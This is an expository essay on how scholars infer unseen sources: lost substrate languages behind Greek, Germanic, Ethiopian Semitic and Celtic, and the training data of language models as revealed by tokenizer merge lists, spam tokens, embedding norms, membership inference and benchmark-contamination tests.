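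Other points support Beekes's approach. If more than half of Greek vocabulary is foreign, a word that generations of scholars have failed to explain is probably foreign. The theory that Pre-Greek was a lost Indo-European language, popular in the mid-twentieth century, cannot explain most of Furnée's words. Verhasselt accepts that several features can together make a foreign origin plausible even if each is weak evidence alone, as with the six criteria for Sardinian. Despite his objections, he considers Beekes's approach the most fruitful available.

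### One language or several

A linguist may show that a thousand Greek words are foreign without showing that any two came from the same language. Meissner doubts that the unexplained Greek vocabulary must represent one language. Verhasselt thinks it more likely came from a range of languages, perhaps including Indo-European ones, because the supposed Pre-Greek area is so large. Greeks also borrowed the words at different times, and Pre-Greek may have had dialects.

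Beekes allowed that Pre-Greek might be a group of closely related languages, and that people in Greece might have spoken other languages too. But his rule of assuming that foreign words are Pre-Greek makes any others hard to detect, because their words are grouped with the Pre-Greek ones. The peculiarities of those words then become part of the reconstruction of Pre-Greek, which may be one reason it contains so many kinds of variation.

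In 1972 Furnée treated the words in his lists as the remains of one language, but from 1979 he divided them between two, one of which he considered related to Georgian. The linguist Karl Horst Schmidt, reviewing this later work, was sceptical because so little is known about the early history of Georgian and its relatives. Still, Furnée's change of mind shows that his lists of variants only weakly supported a single source.

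Work on the Germanic languages deals with this problem more explicitly. Šorgo's *Characteristics of lexemes of a substratum origin in Proto-Germanic* examines 76 words that scholars had attributed to a lost language and judges at least 49 very likely to be non-Indo-European. An earlier version of the study had accepted 85 words. Šorgo rejects a foreign origin for a Germanic word for "temple", for example, because the word can come from an inherited root meaning "to defend".

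Šorgo groups the remaining words only afterwards, by their sounds and structure instead of by region. One recurring pattern is a prefix *a-* that goes with a shortened root. It appears in Germanic *amsl-*, "blackbird", the source of German *Amsel*, while Latin and Celtic have forms that go back to *mesal-*. Of the 49 words, 36 have at least one of the seven most common features of this kind. Šorgo attributes these 36 to a single language or a group of close relatives, possibly spoken by early farmers. At least 13 words remain unassigned.

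Some circularity remains. Šorgo uses the prefix *a-*, and a suffix similar to Greek *-nth-*, as evidence that a word is foreign, and later lists the suffix among the typical features of the lost language. A suffix that helped to select the words is bound to look typical of them. But Šorgo warns that some of the patterns may not be real, since there are so few words, and does not assume that every foreign word fits them.

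### Independent confirmation

A reconstruction is much more convincing when it is confirmed by new evidence that nobody could have used to build it. The best-known case in linguistics began in 1879, when Ferdinand de Saussure published a study of Proto-Indo-European vowels. In most roots, a short vowel stood before a consonant or a similar sound, but some roots had only a long vowel. Saussure proposed that these roots had also once contained a short vowel followed by another sound, and that the vowel became long when that sound disappeared. No language known at the time preserved the missing sounds.

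Scholars later deciphered Hittite, an Indo-European language written on clay tablets in what is now Turkey. In 1927 Jerzy Kuryłowicz pointed out that Hittite had a consonant, usually written *ḫ*, in places where the theory required a lost sound. For example, the long *a* of Latin *pāstor*, "shepherd", should come from a short vowel followed by one of these sounds. The related Hittite verb *paḫs-*, "protect", has *ḫ* in that position.

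Saussure could not have adjusted his theory to fit Hittite, because nobody could read Hittite in 1879. The theory also specified which words should have contained the lost sounds, so the tablets could have contradicted it. But Hittite does not preserve all the lost sounds, and linguists still disagree about their effects. De Decker and Beekes, for instance, disagree about whether Proto-Indo-European had a separate *th*, and therefore about whether *mástax*, "mouth", is related to Latin *mandere*, "chew".

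The nearest equivalent for Pre-Greek would be a reading of Linear A, the older Cretan script from which scribes developed Linear B. Scholars can sound out many Linear A words by giving the signs the values of similar Linear B signs, but they have not agreed on what language the script represents. Verhasselt's 2009 article mentions proposals that the language is Hittite, Luwian, Lycian or a relative of Georgian.

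If scholars could understand the Linear A texts, they could check whether the language distinguished plain consonants from *y*-coloured and *w*-coloured ones, as Beekes's system requires. They could also look for particular words, such as the name of the plant galingale. Linear B scribes spelled it both *kuparo* and, with a special sign, *kuparyo*, and Beekes explained this by a Pre-Greek *ry*. A Linear A word for the plant spelled with the same sign would support him. The ending *-nth-* would be harder to test, because Linear B scribes left out an *n* before another consonant, writing Corinth as *ko-ri-to*, and Linear A scribes may have done the same.

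Texts in Eteocretan, a non-Greek language, already allow a small test. Some Cretans wrote it in the Greek alphabet between about 650 BCE and the third or second century BCE. In 1985 the linguist Raymond Brown examined these texts and found no evidence of the three kinds of consonant that Beekes proposed. This counts only slightly against Beekes, because there are very few texts and the Greek alphabet had no letters for such a contrast. A negative result from Linear A would not rule out a language with these consonants on the Greek mainland either, since Cretans may have spoken a different one.

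A reading of Linear A would be independent evidence only if scholars reached it without relying on the theories they wanted to test. The Georgian scholar Rismag Gordeziani has combined Furnée's and Beekes's material with prefixes and suffixes that he believes he has found in Linear A. If someone used that combined list to read the tablets, any Pre-Greek they found there would not independently support Furnée's or Beekes's theories, because the list includes their material.

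## Two claims about grammar, from Ethiopia and the British Isles

Most of the evidence for the lost languages of Sardinia and Greece consists of words. Grammar is harder to trace to a source because languages have fewer ways to differ in it. A subject, a verb and an object can be arranged in only six orders, so unrelated languages often share an order by chance, but they are much less likely to share a long word for holly.

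Yet people who give up their language may leave more traces in the grammar of the new one than in its vocabulary. Thomason (2009), in *How to Establish Substratum Interference*, contrasts this with ordinary borrowing, which almost always begins with words. In Peru, some people who speak Quechua as their first language and Spanish as their second have brought many Spanish words into Quechua. Their Spanish has fewer Quechua words but shows more Quechua influence on its structure.

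The influence of one language on another may show only in how often a construction is used. In Montana, young people who grew up with English and are learning Salish, the language of their tribes, tend to put the subject first, as English does. Salish normally puts the verb first. Sentences with the subject first are still correct Salish, but they used to be rare.

Thomason counts contact as a cause of a change if the change would have been less likely outside that contact situation. This is close to the causal claim about a model.

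### Thomason's four requisites

To show that one language changed the structure of another, a linguist has to prove four things:

1. The languages were in contact, and the contact was intense enough for grammatical features to pass between them.
2. They share a variety of features, from at least two parts of the language, such as its sounds and its sentence structure.
3. The source language had these features before the contact.
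4. The receiving language did not have them before the contact.

Loanwords are the easiest proof of contact, but there may be few of them when speakers shift from one language to another. If every speaker of the older language shifted, there may be no identifiable source language left for comparison.

Thomason asks for several shared features because contact close enough to transfer one usually transfers others. In *Linguistic areas and language history*, she adds that a single shared feature is puzzling whether it is common or rare. A common feature could easily have arisen independently in each language. A rare one should be harder to pass on, so it is odd that nothing else came with it.

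The requirements about earlier history establish that a language changed and which language influenced the other. Chipaya, a language of Bolivia, has borrowed many words and a plural ending from its neighbour Aymara, and the two languages share many structural features. But Chipaya has no known relatives, so linguists cannot reconstruct an earlier form of it, and it may always have had the features it shares with Aymara.

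A linguist who has met all four requisites should still look for causes inside the receiving language. Sometimes internal causes and contact with another language both contribute. Old English had the sounds *v* and *z* only as variants of *f* and *s*. The variants became separate sounds partly because English lost its double consonants and some final syllables, and partly because it borrowed French words beginning with *v* and *z*.

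### Cushitic influence in Ethiopia

Amharic, Tigrinya and the other Semitic languages of Ethiopia and Eritrea are related to Arabic and Hebrew. According to the most widely accepted view, Semitic speakers crossed the Red Sea from Arabia in the first millennium BCE and met speakers of Cushitic languages, a family that includes Oromo. Many Cushitic speakers then shifted to Semitic. The two families are still neighbours, and the Semitic languages have many Cushitic loanwords, so the contact is beyond doubt.

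The shared features involve pronunciation, grammar and word order. Thomason's list in *When is language contact the best explanation for a linguistic change?* (2016) includes a *k* pronounced with rounded lips, a new future tense, the near-total loss of the dual (a special form for two of something), and a new basic word order with the verb last. Crass and Meyer, in *Ethiosemitic-Cushitic Language Contact*, add compound verbs formed with the verb "to say".

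Thomason considers these features old in Cushitic because the Cushitic languages of Ethiopia arguably have all of them, though sometimes in a modified form. In *Language Subareas in Ethiopia Reconsidered*, Zaborski (2010) notes that the most archaic Cushitic languages all put auxiliary verbs after the main verb, as if English speakers said "eaten have", and concludes that their common ancestor already put the verb last. Another language family may have encouraged that order, but this doesn't affect the Ethiopian case as long as Cushitic had it before Semitic speakers arrived.

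The claim also needs evidence that the features were new in Semitic, since Semitic and Cushitic both belong to the Afro-Asiatic family and could have inherited them from a common ancestor. Thomason says that Proto-Semitic, the reconstructed ancestor of the Semitic languages, definitely lacked them. Ge'ez, the old literary language of Ethiopia, provides written evidence too. It kept the Semitic word order, according to a passage by the linguist Robert Hetzron that Yemane Tesfay quotes in *Semitic Words Found in Tigrinya but Not in Ge'ez*. Tigre, the northernmost living language of the group, allows both the Semitic and the Cushitic order, and the other living languages have only the Cushitic one. Hetzron inferred that Cushitic had changed the word order of the different branches separately and fairly late.

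Another proposed feature, the ejectives in the Semitic languages of Ethiopia, is less secure. Ejectives are consonants pronounced with a small burst of air from a closed throat. The linguist Wolf Leslau attributed this pronunciation to Cushitic influence. Edward Ullendorff replied that it may go back to Afro-Asiatic, in which case Cushitic may only have helped Semitic preserve it.

Looking for internal causes also shortens the list. Languages that put the verb last tend to have certain other features, such as saying "the house in" instead of "in the house". Zaborski listed 28 possible features shared across the region, but Crass pointed out that some of them were related to word order, so they are not 28 independent pieces of evidence. Putting the verb last doesn't explain a *k* with rounded lips or the loss of the dual, however, so the case for Cushitic influence remains strong.

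It is less clear which Cushitic languages were responsible. Hetzron attributed the changes in Tigre to Beja, those in Tigrinya to Agaw, and those in most of the Gurage languages to Sidaama. Zaborski thinks Cushitic obviously influenced Amharic but considers the usual attribution to Agaw unproven. Many scholars think Semitic also influenced Cushitic. The claim that Cushitic influence caused the changes is better supported than claims that trace them to a single Cushitic language.

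### Celtic, Berber and Egyptian

Irish, Welsh and their closest relatives, known as the Insular Celtic languages, differ in several ways from most other Indo-European languages. Around 1900 the Welsh scholar John Morris-Jones noticed that they resemble Afro-Asiatic languages in many of these ways. Some later scholars concluded that people in the British Isles had spoken a Semitic or Berber language, or a similar one, before shifting to Celtic.

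Matasović (2012) sets out some of the parallels in *The substratum in Insular Celtic*. The verb comes first in both Old Irish, where "the man carries the sword" is literally "carries the man the sword", and Berber, as in "wrote Ahmed a letter". Old Irish and Ancient Egyptian both have prepositions with personal endings. Old Irish has *dom*, "to me", and *duit*, "to you", and Egyptian has *jm-j*, "with me", and *jm-f*, "with him". Irish speakers said that a man was "at killing" his enemy to mean that he was killing him, and Egyptian had a similar construction with "in".

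The most detailed case for a connection is Orin Gensler's unpublished 1993 dissertation, which compared twenty such features across a sample of about 70 languages. Gensler found that the more unusual ones rarely occur together in the same language outside Celtic, Afro-Asiatic and the rest of Africa. Matasović considers this close to proof that Celtic and Afro-Asiatic were somehow connected.

Matasović suggests that unrelated languages along the Atlantic coasts of Europe and Africa once shared many features, and that Celtic acquired some of them from languages we cannot identify. He does not infer that anyone in prehistoric Britain spoke an Afro-Asiatic language, because some of the unusual features of Celtic also occur in Basque or in West African languages outside that family. In Old Irish, for example, the word for "cow" begins with *b* in "her cow", *v* in "his cow" and *m* in "their cow".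 Fulbe, one of these West African languages, changes the first consonant of a verb when its subject is plural.

Thomason finds the parallels intriguing but is not convinced by the claim of Semitic or Berber influence, because there is no solid evidence of contact. Seafarers could have reached the British Isles, but nobody has shown that they settled there in large enough numbers to change the language. Matasović counts 38 words shared by the Irish and Welsh branches that have no plausible Indo-European etymology, and none has a known Afro-Asiatic source. Proposed Semitic place names are no more persuasive. One scholar derived the name of Ireland from a Semitic phrase meaning "isle of copper", but Isaac, in *Celtic and Afro-Asiatic*, objects that this would have produced Old Irish *Íriu* instead of the actual *Ériu*.

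Isaac's main objection concerns dates. The Welsh word *gennyf*, "with me", was two separate words, *kanta mī*, until the Celtic languages of Britain and Ireland lost their final syllables in the fifth and sixth centuries CE. The same losses made the changes at the beginning of words, as in the Irish for "cow", part of the grammar. Before then, they were minor adjustments in pronunciation between neighbouring words. Another of Gensler's features, a singular verb with a plural subject, appeared only after about 900.

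If contact caused these changes, people must still have been speaking the other language in Britain or Ireland at the time. We know of Latin, Old English and Norse speakers there, but we have no trace of an Afro-Asiatic language. Defenders sometimes reply that a feature can survive in everyday speech for generations before anyone writes it down. Isaac answers that these features would have had to go unwritten for many centuries.

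Isaac also offers an internal explanation for the position of the verb. Early Celtic inherited a rule that put short, unstressed words second in the sentence, and then developed another rule that an unstressed object pronoun had to follow part of the verb. A sentence with such a pronoun could satisfy both rules only if part of the verb came first. Gaulish, a Celtic language of France and northern Italy, had some such sentences by the first century BCE, so the development had begun outside the British Isles.

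The dates and geography are difficult too. Egyptian had many of the features by about 3000 BCE, more than three thousand years before Irish and Welsh acquired the full set. The most likely route between them runs through Spain, but the known ancient languages there, such as Iberian and an early form of Basque, were of a very different type. The Celtic languages, the supposed borrowers, also have 93% of Gensler's features on average, while Arabic, Hebrew, Berber and Egyptian, the relatives of the supposed source, have only 60%.

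These objections are strongest against a direct link with Afro-Asiatic. Matasović's version avoids some of them by not naming a language, but this also makes it harder to test, because nobody can check whether an unidentified language had personal endings on its prepositions. Matasović also thinks that Britain and Ireland had different languages before Celtic, because most of their unexplained words differ. If so, those languages must have had similar grammars for Irish and Welsh to have acquired the same features from them, and there is no separate evidence for that similarity.

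### Many weak resemblances

Gensler conceded that individual features might prove little and relied on their combined weight. Isaac replies that if no single feature requires an explanation by contact, the whole set cannot require one. That is too strict, because ten identical wrong answers in an exam might show that a student copied from a neighbour even though no single one of them does.

Thomason's view is closer to this ordinary reasoning. Other things being equal, she prefers one outside explanation for a varied set of changes to a separate internal explanation for each, even if each internal explanation is plausible. Her example is the ancient languages of northern India, which share several innovations with the Dravidian languages, now spoken mainly in the south. These include consonants pronounced with the tongue curled back, a way of marking quotations and a second form of the verb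 for causing someone to do something. Linguists can suggest an internal origin for each, but the suggestions are unrelated, whereas contact with Dravidian speakers would explain all the innovations. The theory is still controversial, partly because there are few early Dravidian loanwords.

The argument works only if the features are independent. Suppose three features each occur in one language in eight. If they are unrelated, one language in 512 should have all three by chance, or about ten of the world's roughly 5,000 languages. But if languages with the first feature nearly always have the other two, about 625 languages will have all three, and finding them together is no more surprising than finding the first alone.

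Isaac argues that several of Gensler's features are related in this way. A language that puts the verb before its object usually puts a noun before its adjective too, and three of the features concern the structure of relative clauses. After removing such duplicates and the features that arose too late, Isaac has eight left for the fourth century. Isaac raises further objections to five of them, which leaves three. One of these three is the use of family words in expressions such as Irish *mac léinn* ("student", literally "son of learning"), which resembles the Arabic for "traveller", literally "son of the road".

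Some of these exclusions are debatable. Isaac rejects certain features because they are common around the world, but a common feature can still provide a little evidence. Isaac also thinks that an internal explanation makes contact redundant, whereas Thomason would accept both causes if the evidence for each were equally good. In the Celtic case, however, the evidence for contact is missing.

### Invalid arguments

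Some scholars argue that a change must have come from contact because nobody can find a cause for it within the language. Thomason rejects this argument because historical linguists cannot explain the vast majority of known changes, so a change without a known cause is ordinary. Similarly, a chatbot's unexplained habit is not in itself evidence of unusual training data.

It is equally wrong to argue that a feature must be foreign because it is rare. The source language would have had to develop the rare feature too, so the argument doesn't explain how the feature arose. Some dialects of Shuswap, a language of western Canada, developed a distinction between "we, including you" and "we, but not you" without any detectable outside influence, although some linguists have said that a language is so unlikely to develop separate words for these meanings that it must have acquired them from a vanished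 neighbour.

Rarity can still be useful when linguists know both languages. In Zay, a Semitic language of Ethiopia, the same prefix means "from", "since" and "if". Crass and Meyer found that several neighbouring Semitic and Cushitic languages extend the word for "from" in this way, and that the step from "since" to "if" seems uncommon elsewhere. They conclude that contact produced or reinforced the pattern. This is a reasonable inference for neighbouring languages, but it does not establish which language had the pattern first.

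Thomason also rejects two arguments against contact. A lack of loanwords does not rule it out. The same change happening elsewhere without contact does not rule it out either, because many changes can happen both with and without contact. The lack of Afro-Asiatic loanwords in Celtic therefore does not disprove the theory, but it leaves its defenders without the easiest evidence of contact.

### Languages nobody can identify

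In 2009 Thomason wrote that nobody could successfully attribute a change to "an unidentified long-vanished substrate language", because a claim about contact has to specify the contact situation. Taken literally, this would exclude much of the work on Sardinian and Greek, as well as Matasović's theory about Celtic.

Her 2016 talk is less strict. It discusses research by Ante Aikio and John Weinstock on Saami, the languages of the indigenous people of northern Scandinavia. Saami has at least several hundred words of unknown origin, many for animals and landscape features. Some contain consonant combinations foreign to the family, and some correspond irregularly between the Saami languages, as if speakers had borrowed them separately. Linguists use much the same signs to find pre-Roman words in Sardinian.

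Thomason points out that there is no direct evidence of the lost language or languages, so nobody can prove the contact or show what the source was like before it. She still finds an unknown source more appealing than an internal one, and "maybe" better than leaving the words unexplained. She seems to count this explanation among those she calls flawed but promising, rather than those she calls fatally flawed.

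Much of the apparent contradiction disappears if we separate words from grammar. Several hundred words with foreign sound patterns are evidence that the people who used them had contact with speakers of another language, even if we cannot identify that language. A change in word order is not by itself evidence of contact, because languages often change word order without outside influence. A linguist who attributes such a change to an unknown language has to assume both that the language existed and that it had the right word order.

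Foreign words do not fill this gap. Proto-Germanic, the ancestor of English and German, had many words without an Indo-European etymology, but Thomason denies that this shows foreign influence on its structure. She also doubts that all these words must be foreign, since people sometimes replace or distort their own vocabulary on purpose. Speakers of Delaware, a Native American language, did so in the seventeenth century to keep secrets in wartime. She admits that such deliberate change may be a remote possibility for Germanic.

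A vanished language is easier to infer if it has surviving relatives. Thomason thinks it quite possible that some neighbours of modern Tibetans speak languages related to those that Tibetan replaced. If so, linguists could compare these languages with Tibetan and reconstruct what the lost ones were probably like. In 2009 she thought it was too early for strong claims, because scholars still disagreed about the family tree and many of the languages were poorly documented.

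### Not proved and did not happen

When a claim fails one of the four requisites, Thomason concludes only that nobody can prove it. For example, three language families in the Pacific Northwest share many unusual features. Linguists have to reconstruct the most widespread of these for the ancestors of all three families, so they cannot show that any of the languages acquired them from another. Specialists still think some probably spread through contact, because the alternatives are coincidence or a common ancestor too ancient to detect.

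Isaac goes further and calls the Afro-Asiatic theory of Celtic wrong. A lack of evidence for the theory would not be enough to show this, so Isaac relies on the late dates of the features and on what we know about the languages in between. The conclusion covers only Afro-Asiatic, since Isaac accepts that people in Britain and Ireland spoke other languages before Celtic and leaves open whether these influenced Celtic.

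Thomason uses American Hungarian to show how completely evidence of a real influence could disappear. Hungarian speakers in the United States have borrowed from English and are gradually losing their language, which has become simpler and now tends to put the verb before the object. If English vanished without leaving any texts or relatives, a linguist comparing American Hungarian with older Hungarian a thousand years later would see the changes but would probably not suspect contact.

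The opposite mistake is to assume that a known language shift must have changed the grammar. The linguist Edgar Polomé wrote that the earlier peoples of northern Europe "must have influenced in some way" the language of the Indo-European newcomers. Thomason disagrees, because many shifts, perhaps most, don't change the structure of the new language, especially when the people who shift are a small minority. Most Native American communities have shifted almost entirely to English. They have given American English many place names and a few other words, but have not changed its grammar.

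## Spam phrases in OpenAI's token list

Developers who keep their training data private often publish their tokenizers, because customers pay by the token and want to estimate what a query will cost. The tokenizer that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o in 2024 has hundreds of tokens that are phrases from Chinese gambling and pornography sites. These phrases became tokens automatically because they were common enough in the sample of text used to build the tokenizer. They are therefore direct evidence about that sample, but they don't show whether OpenAI also trained its models on the same text.

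### How a token list reflects its sample

Suppose a tokenizer's sample has only four words: *cat* six times, *bet* five times, *car* three times and *get* twice. The most frequent pair of adjacent letters is *ca*, with nine occurrences, so byte pair encoding makes it the first new token. The next is *et*, with seven, followed by *cat*, *bet*, *car* and *get*. If a betting advertisement adds ten more copies of *bet*, the order becomes *et*, *bet*, *ca*, *cat*, *car*, *get*. Someone who saw only the two lists could tell that *bet* was more common in the second sample.

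Real tokenizers first split text into words, often at the spaces, and never join letters across a split. But Chinese has no spaces between words, so a whole phrase can become a single token if enough pages repeat it.

A token list can also show what was missing from the sample of text used to build it. Computers store text as bytes, which have 256 possible values, and some software gives a tokenizer tokens only for the values that occur in its sample. *TokEval* (2026) reports that three tokenizers built from English text alone had no token for some bytes, and so could not represent any text that contained them.

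Other tokens are only steps in building longer ones. In the toy example, *et* is on the list, but a model would never receive it as input, because *bet* and *get* have tokens of their own. *Pruned BPE* (2026) describes a tokenizer that hides such intermediate tokens from the model. A token can therefore be very common in the tokenizer's sample but hardly ever appear in the model's training data.

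### Estimating the mixture

The order of the tokens also lets researchers estimate how much of each kind of text the sample contained. In *Data Mixture Inference*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) treat every merge as evidence that the merged pair was more frequent than any other pair at that step.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sample mixes English with computer code. The pair *th* occurs 20 times in a page of English and 4 times in a page of code, and *an* occurs 15 times and 3 times. A semicolon followed by a line break occurs 12 times in a page of code and never in English. If the tokenizer merged *th* first, English must make up at least 29% of the sample, since otherwise the semicolon pair would have been more frequent and merged first. If it merged the semicolon pair next, ahead of *an*, English can make up at most 37.5%.

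Each further merge adds more limits of this kind. These limits may conflict slightly because researchers have to count pairs in their own text, not the developer's. Hayase and colleagues therefore look for the mixture that violates the limits least. When they tested this on tokenizers built from known mixtures of five languages, their estimates were typically off by about 0.02 percentage points. The typical error was more than one percentage point for mixtures of five kinds of English text, such as books and web pages, which share most of their vocabulary.

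An estimated 39% of the sample for GPT-4o's tokenizer was not in English, compared with 3.2% for GPT-3.5's. About 63% of the GPT-3.5 sample was code.

These estimates describe the text used to build the tokenizers, and the models may have learned from a different mixture. Meta reported that books made up 4.5% of the training data for its first Llama model, but Hayase and colleagues estimate that they made up 23.1% of the tokenizer's sample, and suspect that Meta built the tokenizer from different text. For Llama 3, Meta copied the first 100,000 merges from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 tokenizer, so most of Llama 3's merge list reflects text that OpenAI had collected.

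### Gambling and pornography

In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had experts label the more than 1,600 tokens in GPT-4o's list that are longer than two Chinese characters. The experts judged 773 (46.6%) polluted, including 459 about online gambling and 219 about pornography. They found no polluted tokens in GPT-4's list. GPT-5 and gpt-oss have the same list as GPT-4o.

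The team also tried to estimate how much spam the data contained. Tokens later in a list are generally rarer, and public collections of text show roughly how frequency falls with position. The token at position 185,946 in GPT-4o's list is the name of a Japanese pornographic actress. The team estimated from this position that pages related to her made up about 0.5% of the Chinese data. When they mixed such pages into a public collection at that rate and built a new tokenizer from it, her name appeared at position 181,497.

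This shows that 0.5% could produce the token, but fewer pages that repeated the name more often might also produce it. The estimate assumes that OpenAI's pages mentioned her about as often as those in Common Crawl. In a separate check on mC4, a public dataset, the method estimated that 3.13% of the Chinese text was polluted, when the true figure was 2.14%. The team acknowledges that it cannot verify its estimate for GPT-4o.

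GPT-4o handles these phrases badly. It correctly explained 43.7% of them, compared with 88.0% of ordinary Chinese tokens, and could repeat only 54.2%. The older GPT-4 Turbo explained 72.2% and repeated all of them. Its tokenizer splits the phrases into smaller pieces that the model learned from other text. GPT-4o receives each phrase as a single token, without the separate characters, so it can explain the phrase only if it learned what that token means.

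### The gpt-oss vectors

A model represents each token by a vector, a long list of numbers that training adjusts. Outsiders cannot inspect GPT-5's vectors, but anyone can download those of gpt-oss. In September 2025 a researcher measured the size of each gpt-oss vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The vector (3, 4), for example, has size 5.

About 936 vectors had a size of around 2, while those of common words such as "code" exceeded 240. Many training methods shrink all of a model's numbers slightly at every step, so a token that never occurs may end up with a very small vector. The researcher concluded that the 936 tokens had probably never occurred in training. Nearly all of them were either single bytes that ordinary text rarely or never contains or tokens that OpenAI had reserved for special purposes, so their absence was unsurprising.

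Several of the spam phrases, by contrast, had vectors with sizes between 195 and 213, among the largest for any tokens outside the basic English character set. The researcher took the 50 Chinese tokens with the largest vectors and asked three versions of GPT-5 and both versions of gpt-oss to translate each one and name its language. Each model had four tries per token.

The published results list 49 phrases. The full GPT-5 was right all four times on 18 of them and wrong all four times on 19. All five models consistently recognised the name of a Chinese military website, and none ever translated "lottery every day can", a fragment of gambling spam. Anthropic's Claude 4, which the researcher used as a control, always answered correctly, so the phrases can be translated. But Claude has a different tokenizer and, like GPT-4 Turbo, probably splits them into smaller pieces.

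The correct answers are good evidence that some of the phrases were in the GPT models' training data. A model cannot work out a token's meaning from its spelling, and it is unlikely to guess a particular website's name four times in a row.

The wrong answers are harder to interpret. The researcher thought that the phrases the models failed to translate were unlikely to have been in the training data. Yet all the phrases in the test had large vectors, and if tokens that never occur in the training data have small ones, these phrases must have been in it. To reconcile the two findings, Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest that the phrases may have appeared only in pretraining, on spam pages that string them together. A model could then learn which phrases go together without learning what any of them means. This would also explain why GPT models sometimes respond to one spam phrase with another.

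### What vector size can show

Critics of the gpt-oss analysis objected that a vector's size depends on more than how often its token occurs. For example, it depends on whether the developer applies the gradual shrinking to these vectors, and on whether the model uses the same vectors both to read and to produce tokens.

Later work supports the conclusion about very small vectors. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, examined four other open models. In the standard encoding of text, 13 of the 256 byte values can never occur. In all four models, exactly those 13 had vectors far smaller than those of the trained tokens. Eleven of the 13 also had vectors among the 936 small ones in gpt-oss.

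Spare rows in the table of vectors gave the team a good baseline for this comparison. Developers often add these rows to bring the table to a convenient size, and no text can select them. In Qwen3.8-27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the 243 spare rows had a typical size of 0.23, compared with 0.93 for ordinary tokens.

Large vectors are much less informative. In the same model, typical vector size rose from 0.78 for rare tokens to 1.11 for common ones, then fell to 1.05 for the most common. In two of the other models, the fall began earlier, and frequency estimates based on size were at least 50 times too low for the bytes in question. So the spam phrases' large vectors suggest that training changed them, but do not show that the phrases were common. They also cannot show when the change happened, since the final vectors reflect both pretraining and post-training.

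### Where the phrases could have come from

The researcher's main conclusion was that GPT-5 had been trained on phrases from adult websites. The phrases are typically used on such sites, but that doesn't show that OpenAI collected the sites themselves.

The researcher noticed that the phrases the models recognised tended to have more search results on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Some of the results were spam, and others were blocklists for moderation software. The number of search results and the number of correct answers had a rank correlation of 0.448, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. The researcher acknowledged that phrases that are common on GitHub may simply be common everywhere. A better test would compare phrases that are equally common on the rest of the web but differ in how often they occur on GitHub.

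Ordinary news sites are another possible source. In mC4, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found a Chinese news page with normal articles in the middle and spam at the top and bottom, where the name of one gambling game appeared 67 times. A developer who excluded every gambling and pornography site could still have collected that page.

Gpt-oss may also have learned some phrases from discussions of OpenAI's tokenizer. Journalists were writing about GPT-4o's polluted tokens by May 2024, and the pretraining text for gpt-oss ran until June. The translation test can support the claim that some of the phrases were in the training data, but it cannot show which of these sources they came from.

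### Membership tests and false alarms

Membership inference means trying to find out whether a model was trained on a particular text. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) treats it as a threat to privacy, because learning that someone's record was in a hospital dataset can reveal that the person was a patient.

The simplest test of whether a model was trained on a text uses the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the text. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) uses this test as an illustration. Training lowers the loss on the training examples, so a low loss suggests that the model has seen the text. But a model also predicts clichés and legal boilerplate well in documents it has never seen.

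A positive result therefore means little unless we know how often the test flags text that was not in the training data. Suppose 10 of 1,000 documents were in the training data and a test detects 9 of them. If it wrongly flags 1% of the other 990, there will be about 10 false alarms, and roughly half of the flagged documents were in the data. If it wrongly flags 10%, there will be 99 false alarms, and only about 8% of the flagged documents were in the data.

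*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that outsiders cannot measure this rate for a commercial model. They would have to train the same model repeatedly without the disputed text, which would be far too expensive even if the developer disclosed the rest of the data.

Many researchers instead measure false alarms on documents written after the model's training data ends. But newer documents mention new people and events, so they may be harder to predict for that reason alone. Choosing documents from just before and just after the cutoff reduces the problem, but the developer may have collected text from their source years earlier, in which case none of the chosen documents were in the training data.

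Another proposal is to compare a published text with unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model never trained on the novels would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because its training data would include reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia articles about him. Publishing a text changes what other people write, and the model may have been trained on their writing.

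They accept three kinds of evidence. An author can hide a random string in a text before publishing it. If the author picked the string from 1,000 possibilities and the model assigns it the highest probability, the chance of a false alarm is at most one in 1,000, provided nobody else copied the string or responded to it. An author can also watermark a text by slightly favouring words from a secret random list, and later check whether a model favours them too. The third kind of evidence is the model reproducing a long, distinctive passage, of perhaps 50 tokens, from a short prompt that does not reveal it.

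By this standard, the translation test on the spam phrases lacks a control. Claude's answers show that the phrases can be translated, but not how often a GPT model would correctly translate a token it had never seen in training. That rate is probably low for the name of an obscure website, but it could be higher for gambling phrases if the model tended to guess "lottery" for any unfamiliar Chinese token.

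### The reordering test

Researchers can control the false-alarm rate for benchmarks, the sets of questions that developers use to compare models, without help from the author or the developer. The questions are often published in an arbitrary order. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) reasoned in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* that a model not trained on a benchmark should have no tendency to assign the published order a higher probability than other orders. The chance that such a model would rate the published order as more likely than all of 99 random reorderings is one in 100.

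To check the method, they trained a small model on Wikipedia text with ten benchmarks mixed in. The test detected all seven benchmarks that appeared at least ten times and missed all three that appeared once. In a further experiment, detection became reliable at about four copies. A model may therefore have seen a benchmark once or twice even if the test is negative.

They then tested four public models on eight benchmarks and found little sign of widespread contamination. The clearest result was for Mistral-7B on a set of science questions. If the model had not seen the questions, a result at least that strong would have had a probability of 0.001. Since the team had run dozens of tests, they considered even this borderline. BioMedLM, a model trained only on medical literature, served as a negative control and gave no significant results on the main benchmarks.

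*MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the same test to multilingual benchmarks and flagged every model except one. That result is less reliable if the published order was not arbitrary. XQuAD, one of the benchmarks, has several questions about each passage. If the file keeps them together, a model might assign the original order a higher probability without having seen it, because each question makes the next one easier to predict.

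The reordering test also requires the probabilities that a model assigns to a text, which many companies do not reveal. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs only the model's answers. The researchers give a model the opening of a document, ask for many continuations, and measure how much of the real text the continuations reproduce. On Wikipedia articles, the method scored up to 0.64 for versions of GPT-3.5, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. It was less successful on newer models such as GPT-4o.

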